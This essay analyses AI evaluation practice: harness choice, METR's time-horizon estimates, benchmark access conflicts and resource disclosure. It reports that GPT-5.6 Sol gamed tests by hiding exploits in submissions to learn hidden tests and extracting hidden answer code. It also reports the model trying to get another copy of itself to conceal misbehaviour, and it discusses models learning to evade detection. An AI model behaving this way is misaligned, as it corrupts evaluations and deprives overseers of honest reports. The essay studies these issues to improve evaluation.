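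Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, which can include choosing a harness, adjusting prompts and training the model further. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how far this can go with limited computing resources. Frieder's system played the ARC-AGI-3 games in the 2026 Kaggle contest with an openly available language model, one graphics card, nine hours and no internet access. To fit the model's 176 billion parameters within these limits, Frieder removed some of its parts and compressed others to three bits per parameter. Agents tested guesses about each game's rules and saved what they learned in files. The best entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

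By comparison, the highest ARC-AGI-3 score that ARC Prize lists for any model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, is 5.81%. Frieder used a different model, and the hidden games may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of elicitation alone. But an evaluator who had tested open models only in a plain setup would have had little reason to expect a score like Frieder's.

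### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tries to measure a model's maximum capability on long tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times to get each task's length. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle rather than how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

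METR chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small set of development tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Keeping the two sets apart serves the same purpose as Kaggle's private leaderboard. Afterwards METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review any runs that look like cheating.

This procedure had problems in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

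METR published a separate estimate for each way of treating these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all of them come from the same runs.

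A simplified calculation shows how a scoring decision can matter this much. A curve of the kind METR fits can have the form

*p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1 and all the useful evidence comes from 16-hour tasks, then *h* = 16 × *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at such tasks, with 8 honest successes, 2 honest failures and 10 cases of cheating:

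| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 hours |
| Drop the runs | 8 of 10 (80%) | 64 hours |
| Count as success | 18 of 20 (90%) | 144 hours |

A real estimate also uses shorter tasks, but when a model solves nearly all of them, the estimate depends mostly on the long tasks, where the model starts to fail.

Dropping the cheating runs removes a task entirely if the model cheated every time. This left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. Its upper end is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

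Each treatment is also likely to be biased. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, because a model that cheats might have succeeded honestly. Many agents did so on SWE-Bench Pro once they could no longer access the reference solutions. Dropping the runs probably gives too high a figure if the model cheats most on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting cheating as success rewards the model for finding loopholes. Undetected cheating would raise all three estimates, so even 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower bound.

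METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Besides the cheating, its tasks were too short for a model this capable. METR treats any estimate above 16 hours from this set of tasks as unreliable, and even the interval around 11.3 hours extends well beyond 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less.

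The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. That takes time, since an evaluation normally lasts at least one to two weeks even without such repairs. The repairs also wouldn't lengthen the tasks.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested the model was not far beyond others. The conclusion seems reasonable, but METR relied partly on OpenAI's own figures because the independent measurement had failed.

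Cheating in a contest mainly spoils the data, but in a safety evaluation it is also evidence about how the model behaves. OpenAI had told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, since this suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

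This argument is limited because monitoring that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss careful misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that outsiders can't settle the question without deep access to a company's internal systems.

### How the harness decided a ranking

ARC Prize uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, which roughly match the two purposes of comparing models and measuring their ceiling. ARC Prize says the standard harness allows an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers". The other, called the Provider Adapter, is used to measure how well a model performs with its own provider's memory features.

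The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of these scores, and the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The results page doesn't label the harness, but Claude's 97.7% is so far above its standard score that it almost certainly comes from the adapter.

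Claude leads by almost 11 points in the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about 2 points with the adapter. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three models' scores is more than 31 points in the standard harness and 2.5 with the adapter. A test that every leading model nearly completes can show that they are all capable, but it ranks them poorly.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's dispute with ARC Prize centered on whether the standard harness had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products. That would suit a customer choosing between products, though OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the higher scores.

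Low scores from a restrictive setup are the greater danger for a safety evaluator. An evaluator who had run the earlier GPT-6 Astra only in the standard harness, at low reasoning effort, would have reported 17.5% for a model that could solve almost everything with the adapter.

Low effort didn't save money either. In the standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 and the run with no reasoning cost nearly $50,000. Oddly, the model also scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with a little. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so it's hard to tell how much of this was chance.

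The adapter doesn't necessarily show a model's ceiling, because an outside team may build something better. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens and uses it to plan. With OpenAI's July figures, this gives three results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games:

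| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's own harness | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the same model scores far below or far above that average depending on its harness.

The Schema score may be inflated for two reasons. The games are public, so Zeng and colleagues could have adjusted their harness to suit them, and hidden games might produce a lower score. They also ran the model on every game at its second-highest effort setting, reran it at maximum effort on the games where it scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game.

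Letting a system replay the games it fails raises its score even if it plays no better the second time. A system that scores 100 on half its attempts and 0 on the rest would average 50 with one attempt per game, but 75 if it could replay its failures. But replays can't explain most of Schema's gain. If the official score of 13.3% came from attempts that either fully succeeded or scored nothing, replaying the failures would raise it to only about 25%.

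### Who had access to FrontierMath

A resource can also go undisclosed because the test's sponsor owns it. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owns them and has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI says it is free to test any model and publish the results.

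Epoch AI admitted that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough, which had raised concerns among the benchmark's contributors, other researchers and the public. In a reply in the discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it said its contract had limited what it could disclose, but that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

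None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders can't easily check a verbal agreement. A company could also benefit without training on the problems, by testing several versions of a model on them and releasing the one that scored best, as companies could on LMArena. Rivals without the problems couldn't do this, and the agreement, as Epoch AI describes it, doesn't mention this use.

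The holdout set is a better safeguard, because Epoch AI can compare a model's score on problems OpenAI has seen with its score on the others. The size of the set limits how small an advantage this comparison can detect. Suppose a model solves 80% of 250 known problems and 70% of 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a gap of 10 could easily be due to chance. If the model solved only 60% of the held-out problems, the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. A holdout of this size can therefore expose only a large advantage.

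Companies advertise benchmark scores, so readers need to know about any prior-access arrangements when a benchmark is published. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. The model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so it hardly needed leaked answers to do well. But a few points gained from prior access could change the rank of a model near the middle of the table.

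ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies. It lists its donors publicly, and its policy gives sponsors no privileged access to the private tasks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. When ARC Prize tests a commercial model, it has to send tasks to the company's servers, so it requires the company to agree not to retain them. It calls these tasks "semi-private" because some might still leak.

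ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks, which requires knowing how difficult the two sets are. The policy describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as harder, so models should score higher on the semi-private ones. However, in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference may be due to chance or to familiarity with the public games, and it is within the 15 points that ARC Prize allows when it verifies outside submissions.

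### A one-page resource statement

An evaluation is much easier to judge if the evaluator lists the resources the model had. Agent benchmarks already need most of this information, such as the harness and token use. A safety evaluation should also state whether safeguards were active, who had seen the tasks and who could block publication.

Here is such a statement for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Entries marked "normally" describe METR's general method.

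| Item | What METR reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To judge whether the model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | |
| Model version | Final version, plus a "railfree" one | Which version produced the estimates |
| Harness | Apparently ReAct; OpenAI also supplied a guide to its Codex harness | Confirmation, and the reasoning setting |
| Tokens, time and cost | Normally a limit on tokens and time, with a check that the model had enough tokens | All the figures |
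| Attempts and selection rule | Normally six independent runs per task | Whether METR did the same here |
| Network | | Whether the model had internet access |
| Prior access to tasks | Some tasks are private | Whether OpenAI had seen any of them |
| Human help | Normally, staff adjust the harness on development tasks | What they changed for this model |
| Safeguards | Presumably reduced in the "railfree" version | What "railfree" means |
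| Treatment of cheating | A definition, examples and three estimates | How many runs involved cheating, and how many cases the reviewers may have missed |
| Control over publication | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to approve the post | |

The missing token figures matter most for claims about the most a model can do. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of tokens on the longest tasks, even the estimate of 11.3 hours could understate what it can do with a larger budget. The Terminal-Bench experiments with longer time limits suggest that this can happen. METR's usual check reduces the risk, but readers can't tell how much more the model might have done with twice the budget.

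The model version matters too, because refusing a task and being unable to do it are both scored as failures. If METR used the ordinary version, some failures may have been refusals. A count of the cheating runs for each task would also help readers understand how one scoring decision raised the estimate from 11 hours to more than 270.

ARC Prize could complete more of the table for GPT-6 Astra. It published the cost of every run and the amount of reasoning, used one run per result, and by default turns off web search and other tools. It also publishes replays of the games. But all twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit, which also appears in a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* and would exclude them. Evaluators should fill in a resource statement from the records of the actual run, because a general policy may not match what happened.

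Publishing some details could help people misuse a model or cheat on the next test. An evaluator can leave out a dangerous prompt and still report how many tokens the model used. The evaluator should mark any withheld detail as withheld in the statement, since an empty row could also mean that nobody checked.

### Where the comparison with contests fails

Contests with many entrants can rely on rivals to check one another, as MLPerf does. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they don't show rivals their weights. An evaluator may also be testing just one model, in which case there is no runner-up to demand an audit.

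Secrecy also makes results harder to reproduce. The SAT Competition publishes its solvers, so anyone can rerun the winner years later. METR had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to raw reasoning that the public may never get. If another team repeated the method on the public model and got a different result, it couldn't tell whether METR had made a mistake.

The SAT organisers run each solver themselves, so they also know that it stays the same throughout the contest. A safety evaluator that has to use the developer's servers can't confirm that a model stays the same. An agreement not to retain the tasks can help prevent leaks, but it gives less certainty than running the model on a sealed machine.

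Safety evaluators whose access to models is voluntary also find penalties harder to use than contest organisers do. ARC Prize can remove a result, announce that it was invalid or exclude a company permanently, and companies that want a place on its leaderboard have reason to care. A safety evaluator that banned a company would lose access to its models. The public would then know less about those models, while the company might lose very little.

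Developers can also restrict what the evaluator publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check only for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

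This arrangement let OpenAI share technical details that it would not have given to someone free to publish them, and METR disclosed the restriction prominently. But readers can't know whether the report would have been more alarming without the restriction. A better agreement would list in advance the kinds of detail a developer may remove, and guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its overall conclusion.

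Safety evaluations should also have a deadline for publishing results, counted from the end of the test. The developer would have to agree to it before knowing the result. ARC Prize publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of its public release and doesn't let sponsors delay them further. That works for a leaderboard of public models, but a company might use a powerful model internally for months, or never release it, and the 30 days would not begin until release.
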